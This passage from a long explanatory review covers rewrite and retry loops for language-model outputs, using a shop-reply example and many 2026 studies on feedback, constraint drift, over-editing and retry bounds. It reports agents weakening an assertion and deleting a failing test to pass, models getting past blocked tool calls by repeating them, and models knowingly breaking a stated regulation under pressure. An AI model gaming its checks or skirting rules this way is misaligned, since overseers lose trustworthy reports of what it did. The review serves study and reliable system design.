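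The old code was apparently so probable, even with the failed tests in the context, that sampling kept producing it. Greedy decoding wasn't the cause, because these runs used a temperature of 0.7.

In one case, the tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero". The task description omitted that name by mistake, but the feedback included it. Qwen3 Coder Flash named its function "below_zero" and repeated the same code on its second and third attempts. Its fourth response noted the mismatch and attributed it to a copying error in the task, but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to the first. Sonnet 4.6 also started with the wrong name, but changed it on its second attempt and passed.

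Yen and colleagues excluded tasks with this defect from their main coding scores. On the 40 sound tasks in HumanEval Pro, one of the two coding benchmarks, they compared five independent tries with five tries in which the model saw, after each failed try, up to two of the tests it had failed. The first column of figures covers both benchmarks.

| Model | Revisions identical to the last attempt | Solved in five independent tries | Solved in five tries with failed tests shown |
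|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 25.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Without feedback, the four models score similarly, with Gemini 3 Flash the weakest. With feedback, almost 52 points separate the best from the worst. Failure to act on the feedback doesn't explain the whole gap, because working out a bug from a failed test also takes skill. But anyone who chose a model by its first drafts alone could easily pick one that makes poor use of corrections.

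### What the correction has to contain

Missing a requirement that nobody mentioned doesn't show that a model ignores corrections. Yen and colleagues separated these misses from others on the specialist tasks, where they counted the requirements that a model missed in its first attempt but met in its best later attempt. They pooled the results from five models, with 30 tasks each.

The models repaired 36.5 per cent of their failed answers when they started afresh each time with no feedback, and about the same share, 34.4 per cent, when they were shown their earlier answers and told these had failed. They repaired 36.8 per cent with criticism from a model that didn't know the grading requirements, and 73.8 per cent when the critic knew them.

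So in these tasks, detailed criticism did not help unless the critic had the grader's criteria. Handschuh and colleagues' small test of corrections that named the fix also suggested this. The shop's corrections should therefore come from the checker that rejected the draft. A second model asked for general feedback on the reply might suggest a warmer tone and never mention the refund.

The choice of model mattered less here than on the coding tasks. With an informed critic, the five models repaired between 69.8 and 77.1 per cent of the missed requirements, so each left about a quarter unmet even in its best later attempt.

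Telling a model only that its output failed can be enough when the model can find the fault alone. On the two coding benchmarks, this feedback raised Sonnet 4.6's success by 17 to 26 points over five independent tries. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained at most 3.3 points. Sonnet could apparently work out why its code had failed, but a model could not deduce a shop rule it had never seen.

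Keeping the rejected drafts in the context can also help, even though the model may copy them. When Yen and colleagues replaced earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a set of medical questions and by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks. It hardly changed on AdvancedIF and the coding tasks.

### After a blocked action

A correction can also follow an action that a program has stopped. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote formal rules for the tool calls an agent makes, covering which tools it must use, in what order, how often and with what inputs. They gave seven models step-by-step procedures to carry out with simple arithmetic tools. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

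- In the baseline, the program let every call run and scored the finished run.
- In "block-and-warn", it stopped a call that broke a rule and sent a warning. If the model's very next call was identical, the program treated this as a deliberate override and let it run.
- In "soft-block", it stopped the call and reported the error, with no such override, and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

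Models rarely used the override. They repeated the blocked call in 4.08 per cent of cases when it broke a rule about inputs given in the task, 1.08 per cent for rules about the overall order, 0.50 per cent for rules about the number of calls, and 0.16 per cent (2 of 1,213 cases) for rules about which of two branches to take.

The models were counted as obeying over 95 per cent of the warnings, but only an identical repeat of the call counted as disobeying. A model that changed one input and broke the same rule again was therefore counted as complying. One model, Gemma-4-26B, produced most of the data. It triggered about 96,000 of the events for inputs and order, or roughly 270 per run. One call may break several rules at once, but a model that followed its warnings would be unlikely to receive so many.

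Block-and-warn also can't guarantee compliance, because its override is designed to let repeats through. Elkoussy and Perez recorded 3,224 repeats. If the shop's mail program worked this way, the model could send Ms Keller's address by trying twice. A low repeat rate would make this uncommon, but whether it happened would still depend on the model.

The compliance scores in the three settings show how much the models' responses differ. A run's score is the share of the rules it satisfied, with rules about the order and number of calls weighted more heavily. A perfect score is 1.

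| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, 27 points, so it was able to correct many of its baseline violations when warned.

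Soft-block scores worse than block-and-warn for six of the seven models, even though it is stricter, because the score covers the whole procedure and a run that ends early can't satisfy the rules about steps it never reached. Fewer runs finish under soft-block, but it controls more strictly what gets released. With warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the rules better, but the share of its runs that ended in the right answer fell from 94 to 71 per cent.

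### When the user keeps asking for something else

In the experiments so far, the correction was usually the only new request. In a conversation, it may conflict with what the user wants. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size. A simulated user then pushed for changes over six turns, with requests like "Make it more novel".

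After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a side conversation to restate the constraints. The restatements were 97.3 per cent accurate, so the models could plainly still recall the constraints, yet many of their final proposals departed from them. According to the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, the share of runs that departed from at least one constraint ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these departures stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. A second judge found a higher rate for every model.

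Kruthof also tried something close to a rewrite loop, in which another model, GPT-5.4-mini, named the constraints it considered unmet after each of the first five turns. When it named a constraint at one turn, it named the same constraint at the next turn in 65.3 per cent of cases, compared with 50.2 per cent for constraints it hadn't just named.

The comparison has a selection effect, so it doesn't show that warnings made matters worse. The monitor names the constraints that a proposal has trouble with, and those are the most likely to be in trouble a turn later, with or without a warning. Both figures also depend on the monitor's verdicts, which may have been too harsh. It newly named about half of the constraints, whereas Opus found at most about 15 per cent of any model's constraints unmet under pressure. Some warnings may have been false rejections, which left the model no fault to repair.

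A fairer test compares runs with the monitor to runs without it. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the monitor cut the share of non-compliant runs by 26.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 44. Kruthof could not detect a difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-235B. There was only one run for each brief, so the test may have been too small to show the warnings' effects on those three models.

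Reminders of the brief after the second and fourth turns had similarly uneven results. The share of non-compliant runs fell from 55.4 to 36.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4 to 92.1 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. Flash-Lite had responded to the monitor's specific complaints, but with the general reminders its share fell only from 76.3 to 72.4 per cent.

### The wording of the rule

The phrasing of a rule can affect compliance more than the choice of model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, told to watch costs and delivery times. An environmental regulation called for suppliers with a certain certificate on purchases over 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars, while the cheapest uncertified one charged 2,800, delivered faster and offered better quality.

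Picking a certified supplier from a list of five is easy, so inability explains almost none of these results. When the instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time they made a choice. The other two complied 96 and 83 per cent of the time. These rates are high for a rule that almost doubles the price, and they deserve as much attention as the failures.

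Small changes to the text lowered them sharply for some models:

| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small fine that is unlikely to be imposed | Neutral statement that the regulation exists, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

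Each figure comes from 15 to 25 trials, so differences of about ten points mean little. The drop from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash is much larger. Okamoto and colleagues compare it to a known effect in people, who may treat a fine as the price of doing something prohibited. The expected fine was much smaller than the extra cost of a certified supplier, and the model usually recommended an uncertified one. When the fine was large and likely, the model's compliance returned to 100 per cent.

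The last column is a less clear measure of disobedience, because a neutral statement that a regulation exists leaves more room for interpretation than "requires" does, and the assistant also had instructions to save money. But in 96 per cent of about 6,700 violations across the experiments, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and still recommended an uncertified supplier.

Pressure from the user reduced compliance the most. With the neutral wording and a small fine, a message about an urgent deadline lowered every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request". Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100 per cent, but no other model rose above 45 per cent.

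These tests varied the standing instructions, not the corrections, so they offer only indirect evidence about a rewrite loop. It would be sensible for the shop to write "the reply must not promise a refund" without mentioning how rarely anyone complains about such promises. Even then, a message from Ms Keller saying she needs her money today could make the model less likely to comply.

Okamoto and colleagues tried a very mild correction. After the model had recommended a supplier, the user asked, "can you double-check that?" without mentioning a rule or a fault. Models that had broken the regulation often switched to a certified supplier, and those that had complied kept their answer 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The exception was GLM 4.7 Flash, which often abandoned a compliant choice and tended to keep a non-compliant one.

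## How a revision fixes one fault and introduces another

Any rewrite loop can lose compliance, as happened with GLM 4.7 Flash, because the model has to write the whole text again, including the passages that already followed the rules.

A model usually copies text reliably, but a long text gives it many chances to make an error. If it reproduced each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it would copy a 200-token passage exactly only about 82 per cent of the time. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as writing "soon" for "shortly".

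Models also tend to change more than a fix requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair that would work. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them unrequested checks and conversions. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Other models fixed the same bug by adding as few as two lines.

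Unrequested changes can add up over many edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit documents and then reverse each edit, which should have restored the original. After 20 instructions, three of the best models of early 2026 had lost an average of 25 per cent of the content. The edits were complex, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. Corrections are usually much simpler.

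Models often still comply with earlier constraints after a revision. In the small trials of *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), models received a constraint on a program and then an unrelated request. They still followed the constraint in all fifteen trials with a narrow request and in all eight that required restructuring the program. However, each program was a single file, and the constraint was given in its own message.

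### Correct code that did not stay correct

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured how often a model loses a correct answer by revising it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 30 faulty Python functions from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with tests, and had it revise each function three times. They tried six variations of the feedback and repeated everything five times, for a total of 900 runs. The model saw results from only some of the tests, and a function counted as correct if it also passed tests the model never saw.

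The most detailed feedback was a current trace, a report on the code the model was about to revise, with the number of tests passed and up to three failures. It produced the best first revisions, but many of them didn't last:

| Feedback before each revision | Correct after 1st | Correct after 2nd | Correct after 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Current result, pass or fail only | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
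| Trace from an earlier version | 68.7% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| No test results | 68.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

With current traces, the share of runs that had produced correct code *at some point* rose steadily, from 82.0 to 84.7 and then 85.3 per cent. But this measure still counts runs that later lost the correct version, which made up 16.0 per cent of all runs by the end.

In the 150 runs with current traces, 123 functions were correct after the first revision. The second revision fixed four more and broke 26 of the 123.

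In probability theory, a state is absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. Gao and colleagues conclude that correctness was non-absorbing here, meaning that the next revision could make a correct program incorrect again.

The experiment's findings are limited because it forced the model to revise even after it had succeeded, whereas a sensible revision loop would have stopped there. The model was also small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

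A second experiment suggests that the set-up mattered a great deal. Gao and colleagues started the same model from correct programs and allowed it to return the code unchanged. When given a current trace, the model broke only 5 of 135 programs. In all five cases, it replied "STATUS: DONE" without including any code, which the system treated as a failed patch.

Whether another revision helps on average depends on two rates. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct now, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong one, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The change in the share of correct programs is

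$$q_{\text{next}} - q = (1-q)\,\alpha - q\,\beta$$

so another revision does harm on average when *q* is greater than α/(α + β). In the second round with current traces, the model repaired 4 of 27 wrong programs (α ≈ 0.15) and broke 26 of 123 correct ones (β ≈ 0.21). Revising everything was therefore harmful once more than about 41 per cent were correct, and 82 per cent already were.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about models that check their own answers to questions. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time, and revising its answers corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones but makes 3 per cent of the right ones wrong. Its accuracy falls by almost 1 percentage point, because it gains 2 points from the corrections and loses nearly 3 from the new errors. So the better a model's first answers are, the more careful a developer has to be about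 asking it to revise them all.

Outdated feedback can lead a model to reintroduce a fault it has already fixed. One HumanEval function had to shift each letter by 4 places in the alphabet, and the faulty version shifted it by 12. After the model fixed this, Gao and colleagues gave it the old error report as if it described the new code. The model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five repetitions.

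Qwen2.5-14B broke 34 of 135 correct programs when it received outdated reports, compared with 4 when the reports were current. It also broke 17 when it received neutral text of the same length, so the request to revise probably caused some of the harm, whatever the report contained. The software that sends the reports can prevent outdated ones from reaching the model by storing each report with a fingerprint of the draft it describes and sending it only with that draft.

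### More rules, more to lose

A rewrite loop normally revises only drafts that have failed, but a draft that breaks one rule may follow nine others, and the revision could break any of those nine.

Suppose a revision fixes the named fault 90 per cent of the time and has a 3 per cent chance of breaking each rule that the draft obeyed. If there is one other rule, the revision satisfies every rule about 87 per cent of the time. If there are nine others, that falls to about 68 per cent (0.9 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.68), even though the model fixes the named fault equally often in both cases.

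This calculation treats the rules as independent, which is roughly what Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found for first drafts. She gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter, and checked every rule by program. With eight rules, the models obeyed each one about 41 per cent of the time but obeyed all eight only 5.7 per cent of the time. (Multiplying 0.41 by itself eight times gives less than 0.1 per cent. The real figure is probably higher because models and rules differ so much, and a strong model with easy rules passes far more often than the average suggests.)

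The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50 per cent chance of following every rule when given seven rules, and twelve of the fifteen models fell below it at three or fewer. Having the model check and revise its own output raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven rules to eight but did not raise Claude Opus 4.7's.

Many of these rules are much harder to follow than the shop's. As more rules were added, success rates fell most for those that require counting or tracking something across the whole text. A ban on one word kept 89 per cent of its single-rule success rate with eight or more rules. A ban on email addresses is probably closer to the one-word ban.

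Failures on different rules were mostly independent, and the main exception was among rules that depend on the same feature of the text. If a model writes the wrong number of sentences, it fails every rule that depends on that number. A model that deletes a sentence to fix one fault also changes the sentence count, the word count and perhaps the last word of the reply, so the revision can break other rules.

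*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tests repair on prompts with many rules. The IBM researchers wrote 538 prompts with up to ten rules each. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88 per cent of the rules when a prompt had two and 66 per cent when it had ten. Part of the decline came from what the researchers call soft conflicts, pairs of rules that are hard but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word.

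The "Detect+Repair" method uses one round of rewriting. A judge model lists the rules that the reply broke. The repair prompt then gives the model the original request with all its rules, the reply, and the list of violations. Its instructions are to follow every rule while "making only necessary changes and keeping the rest of the text unchanged", and not to break any rule the reply already followed.

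This request is about as clear as it can be, but the gain was small. With ten rules, the best practical method raised Llama's rate from 66 to 70 per cent. That method used almost the same wording but generated five rewrites and had the judge choose one. Detect+Repair also improved on the original replies, but by less than four points. The largest gain for any model was seven points, with two rules.

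The judge was part of the problem, since it was right only 73 per cent of the time. When exact rule-checking programs chose among the five rewrites instead, the rate reached 75 per cent, so the model had often written a better version that the judge did not choose. In up to 7 of the 538 cases, rewriting also made a reply stop addressing the user's question, a fault that none of the ten rules covered.

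### Rechecking every rule

Suppose the model's first draft to Ms Keller breaks only rule A: "We are sorry about the kettle. A colleague will look into it and write to you at m.keller@example.com." When told to leave out the email address, the model returns: "We are sorry about the kettle. A colleague will look into it, and you will have your £40 back by Friday."

The revision removes the address, as instructed. But the model had to end the sentence some other way, and a refund was a likely subject because Ms Keller's message is about a broken kettle she has paid for. The revision promises her one, which breaks rule B, a rule the first draft obeyed. If the shop's program checks only for an address, it finds none and sends the promise.

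The remedy for new faults is to run every check on every revision. This takes more work, particularly when a person or a second model has to do the checking, and it increases false rejections. If each of ten checkers wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good replies, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of good replies will fail at least one check.

Rechecking the output against every rule finds new faults but doesn't prevent them. The next correction might point out the refund, and the model might then remove it and restore the address. Sending all the rules with each correction makes this less likely, as does listing all current violations together.

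Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested a loop of this kind. After each revision, programs checked every rule and reported all remaining violations. The loop stopped when a draft passed every check or after eight revisions. The tasks combined requirements such as an exact word count, words in set positions and forbidden words. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0 per cent, while the small Qwen3 1.7B succeeded 17.4 per cent of the time. Strong models can therefore almost always fix one fault without creating another on short tasks with exact feedback. Among the runs that failed, roughly half to 70 per cent, depending on the task type, ended with the same text three times in a row. Another 8 to 14 per cent ended by cycling through two to four drafts.

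### Keeping a version that passed

The simplest way to protect a draft that has passed every check is to stop revising it. In Gao and colleagues' runs with current traces, using a perfect checker to stop at the first correct version would have raised the share that ended correct from 69.3 to 85.3 per cent.

Real checkers are less reliable, and a loop that stops at the first acceptance will return faulty output if the checker wrongly accepts it. When Gao and colleagues replayed all 900 runs and stopped each one as soon as the model itself marked the code as finished, 29.5 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong. When they also required the code to pass the visible tests, that figure fell to 2.4 per cent. The share of runs that ended with accepted, correct code rose from 70.3 to 77.8 per cent, because the loop kept revising code that the model had wrongly marked as finished.

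The shop might have a good reason to keep revising a draft that has passed, such as wanting a warmer tone. Its program can store the accepted draft and replace it only when a later version passes every check. If the checker detects a refund promise in the warmer version, the shop sends the stored draft.

Gao and colleagues tested a protected revision loop that stored the last version to pass an extra set of tests and rejected patches that failed them. When the programs were correct at the start, the ordinary loop broke 13 of 135 and the protected loop broke none. When they were wrong at the start, the ordinary loop repaired 100 of 135 and the protected loop repaired 93. Overall, correct completions fell from 219 to 211 of 270.

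The researchers decided beforehand that the protected loop should produce fewer wrong completions without losing more than five points of correct ones. It failed this test because wrong completions were too rare to compare (one against none) and the true loss of correct ones could have been as large as 8.5 points. Such a guard could block useful repairs, since a program with two bugs may need a first patch that still fails the tests.

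Releasing the best draft is safe only if it has passed every check. If no draft has, the one with the fewest faults may be a good starting point for the next revision, but it still breaks at least one rule.

### Changing only the faulty passage

A correction can quote the faulty words and ask the model to leave everything else alone. Zhu and colleagues tested a short version of this request by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their prompt. Models made smaller edits in all 50 configurations tested. On average, change beyond the minimal repair fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale based on the length of the function. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

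The shop should therefore include a line such as "Change nothing else," even though two-thirds of the excess remained and the model may not follow this instruction either.

Giving the model editing tools doesn't necessarily solve this. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and on average the models preserved 6 points less of the documents than they had without tools. They often used the tools to regenerate whole files. A program that inserts the model's new sentence into the stored draft would leave the other sentences unchanged.

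Even then, the shop would have to recheck the whole reply. A replacement sentence can push the reply over a length limit, make a new promise, or change the meaning of the unedited sentences around it. For example, the old draft might have ended with "This will reach you by Friday", where "this" referred to a replacement kettle. If a new sentence about the customer's £40 were placed just before it, the same words would become a promise of a refund.

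## What repeated attempts add

When a revision keeps the old fault or adds a new one, the loop can ask again. If each revision has an even chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, three in a row will fail one time in eight, and ten in a row about one time in a thousand. Enough attempts would then make failure as rare as desired. But this holds only if earlier failures don't change the odds for later attempts, which is easy to assume but hard to check.

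### A bound on repeated failure

Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, states the condition for workflows in which a model writes something, a sound checker tests it, and the model tries again after a rejection. Suppose there is a number *p* above zero such that, whatever happened in the earlier failed attempts, the checker accepts the next one with probability at least *p*. Then

$$P(\text{no acceptance in } n \text{ attempts}) \le (1-p)^n$$

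The proof takes three steps:

1. The first attempt passes with probability at least *p*, so it fails with probability at most 1 − *p*.
2. The second attempt takes place only if the first has failed. Whatever the failed draft looked like, the second attempt also fails with probability at most 1 − *p*. The chance that both fail is therefore at most (1 − *p*)².
3. Every further attempt multiplies the chance by another factor of at most 1 − *p*, which gives (1 − *p*)ⁿ after *n* attempts.

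Attempts in a rewrite loop aren't independent, because the model reads its rejected draft before it writes the next one. The bound still holds as long as the chance of passing never drops below *p*.

The bound goes to zero as *n* grows, so a loop with no limit on attempts would finish with probability one. Bringing the chance of failure below 1 per cent takes seven attempts if *p* = 0.5, but 90 if *p* = 0.05. If the checker is unsound, more attempts also give bad drafts more chances to be accepted. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one false acceptance over *m* attempts as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the chance of a false acceptance on each attempt.

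The phrase "whatever happened" makes the condition hard to meet. It covers every input and every sequence of failed drafts, so one case with no chance of a compliant reply breaks it. If the model returns the same rejected reply to Ms Keller every time, as it may at temperature 0, *p* is zero for her message. Plain sampling keeps the chance of a compliant reply above zero, but that chance could be one in a billion, which is too small to help a shop that allows three attempts.

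### Why an average is not enough

Developers usually measure an average success rate, which can't establish that the condition holds. Suppose 90 per cent of the shop's messages are easy and pass on each attempt with probability 0.95, while the other 10 per cent are hard and pass with probability 0.10. The average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. Someone who put 0.865 into the formula would expect 0.135³, or about 0.25 per cent of messages, to remain unresolved after three attempts.

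The true figure is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.3 per cent, which is thirty times as many.

| Attempt | Pass rate among messages that reach it | Unresolved afterwards | Unresolved if 86.5% passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 7.3% | 0.25% |

The pass rate falls sharply with each attempt, even though the model does equally well on any given message every time, because the messages left are increasingly the hard ones. The first attempt resolves nearly all the easy messages, so two-thirds of those that reach the second attempt are hard, as are 97 per cent of those that reach the third. Reducing the failure rate to 0.25 per cent would take about 35 attempts. The bound still holds, but the *p* that satisfies its condition is 0.10, so it guarantees only a failure rate of at most 72.9 per cent after three attempts.

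Real tasks often vary in difficulty like this, but more gradually. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) had Pythia models, a family of small open models, make many independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially, as it does with repeated coin tosses. The average across all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because the models had only a tiny chance of solving a few of the problems on each attempt.

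A simple case shows how large the difference can be. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After nine attempts, 10 per cent of the problems remain unsolved. If every problem had the average success rate of 0.5, only 0.2 per cent would remain. Reducing the unsolved share to 1 per cent takes 99 attempts in total.

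Some published arguments that retry loops converge do not address this difficulty. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. A judge model scores each answer, and a low score triggers another attempt, up to three attempts in all. The paper's proof starts as Priami's does, by multiplying together the chances of failure at each attempt, given that the earlier attempts failed. The paper then concludes that the product shrinks exponentially to zero because every factor is below one.

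Repeated attempts may not make eventual success certain unless each attempt has at least some fixed positive chance *p* of succeeding. If the chances of success on successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, every attempt could succeed, but the chance that the first *n* all fail is (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2), which is always above one half.

In Xiong and colleagues' results, the judge flagged 33 of 150 first answers (22 per cent), and 21 of those 33 questions (64 per cent) still had wrong answers after retrying. A wrong answer isn't quite the same as a flagged one, but the questions that reached a second attempt were clearly harder than average. This suggests that a second attempt is more likely to need a retry than a first one, although Xiong and colleagues assume the two are about equally likely when they estimate their system's cost.

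*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes a fixed success rate. It models a system that writes and formally verifies code in four stages, where each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ is 0.5. More than 90,000 simulated trials matched the formula closely, but their outcomes were drawn from the assumed distribution, so they confirm the arithmetic and provide no evidence that a language model behaves this way. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that real success rates drift, and recommend monitoring them.

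### When failed drafts stay in view

In the shop example, every attempt at a given message has the same chance of passing. In a rewrite loop, that chance could fall because failed drafts accumulate in the context and the model may copy them.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with two rates: $p_0$ for the first attempt and a lower $p_1$ for every attempt that follows a failure. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

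$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applies the formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Verdent solved 76.1 per cent of them at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. Three independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 98.6 per cent. Yang's formula gives 81.2 per cent if $p_1$ is 11.3 per cent.

The match proves little, because the formula has one adjustable number and only one result to reproduce. Differences in task difficulty could explain the gap just as well. Yang also reports on USEagent, another coding agent, which began each attempt with no old drafts in its context. It solved 33.2 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5 per cent within five, compared with the 86.7 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Old drafts can't have caused that shortfall, which Yang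 attributes to some tasks being much harder than others.

Better evidence comes from experiments that plant mistakes in the context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models this way on multiple-choice science questions. More than 75 per cent of the models' wrong answers repeated a planted mistake. If one of three wrong options was planted, chance would give about 33 per cent, and more if several were. Recognising the mistake doesn't always help. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried to combine numbers to make 24 after seeing a wrong solution. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than usual even when it had correctly judged the solution to be wrong. In the same situation, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without seeing a wrong solution.

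Deleting the failed drafts would remove this risk, but Yen and colleagues' tests showed that it can also lower success on some tasks. A compromise is to correct the draft once or twice and then start again from the original request. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, recommend this for code. Most of the models they tested, which are now old, lost 60 to 80 per cent of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, and a well-timed fresh start could restore some of it.

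A fresh start also makes it more reasonable to treat attempts at the same message as independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a loop that retries each step from the same starting point, and derives a number of attempts that is enough to make failure rare. The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that the rejection rate stays under a fixed ceiling at every relevant starting point. Clearing the context helps only with the independence assumption, because a hard message is still hard in a fresh context.

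### Where real loops stall

Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, gave models 50 configuration files for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, each with a known security fault. A program accepted a repair if the file was still readable, the fault was gone and a security scanner found no new ones. Otherwise the model saw the scanner's findings and tried again, up to three attempts in all. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 46 of the 50 files:

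| Attempt | Files that reached it | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| 2 | 33 | 28 | 85% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The feedback helped a great deal at the second attempt, so a loop can do far better than its first drafts. The third attempt made only one more repair, whereas a continued rate of 85 per cent would have produced four. Averaged over the three models Chauhan tested, the third attempt added about 2 percentage points.

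Priami's *p* would also be hard to establish by measurement. In these figures, only five files reached the third attempt, and one succeeded. At 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only success rates below about 1 per cent, and even this calculation treats the five files as equally difficult, which the theorem doesn't permit. With *p* = 0.01, the bound would still allow a 37 per cent chance of failure after another hundred attempts. The bound depends on the cases that have already failed several times, and developers have the least data about those.

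A loop can fail to finish because the checker rejects correct output. In two of the 50 files, other parts of the file had the same fault as the part due for repair. The scanner reported whether the fault appeared anywhere in the file, so a correct repair of the right part still failed. If a checker makes this mistake on every attempt, the loop can't finish, and a better correction won't fix it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired three of the 50 files when given a single plain request but not when it went through the loop. Chauhan attributes this to the model overcorrecting in response to feedback. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the loop began with a different prompt, which asked for structured output and did worse than the plain request when each was used once. The loop also repaired 15 files that the plain request didn't, so it did much better overall.

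More attempts can make a model succeed more consistently without enabling it to do much that it couldn't do before. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol try to repair twelve broken proofs in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and ran each task three times. With one attempt and the original error message, 24 of 36 runs produced a valid repair. With up to four attempts and a new error message after each failure, 31 did, but the number of proofs repaired at least once rose only from ten to eleven. The model failed to repair one proof, about renaming in a theory of time, under every version of the procedure, even in a run where it used all four attempts and made only permitted changes. The shop would see the same pattern if most of its failures were due to chance and there were a few messages the model could not rewrite correctly.

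*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes the longest stall, in a case study of a system in which several language-model agents write and repair tests for a company's web application. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports covering ten families of test scenarios. Seven families eventually passed. One of the three that never did went through 113 consecutive reports, with up to 16 retries, without producing a test that could run. A planning agent kept describing sensible tests, but the program could not extract any code from the coding agent's output, so the retries had nothing to repair.

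The other two unsuccessful families had only six reports each and no recorded retries, so they show little about what repetition adds. The seven families that passed each needed at most seven retries. Lee recommends a limit of six or seven, which fits these results, but ten families from one application are weak evidence for a general rule.

Two of the seven successes are also doubtful. In one, the repairing agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with a check that almost any value would pass. In another, it deleted the test that kept failing. Lee puts the strict success rate at 50 per cent instead of 70. Priami's theorem concerns acceptances, which don't show compliance if the model can rewrite the test it has to pass, so the shop's model should have no way to edit rule A.

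### What a clean test record supports

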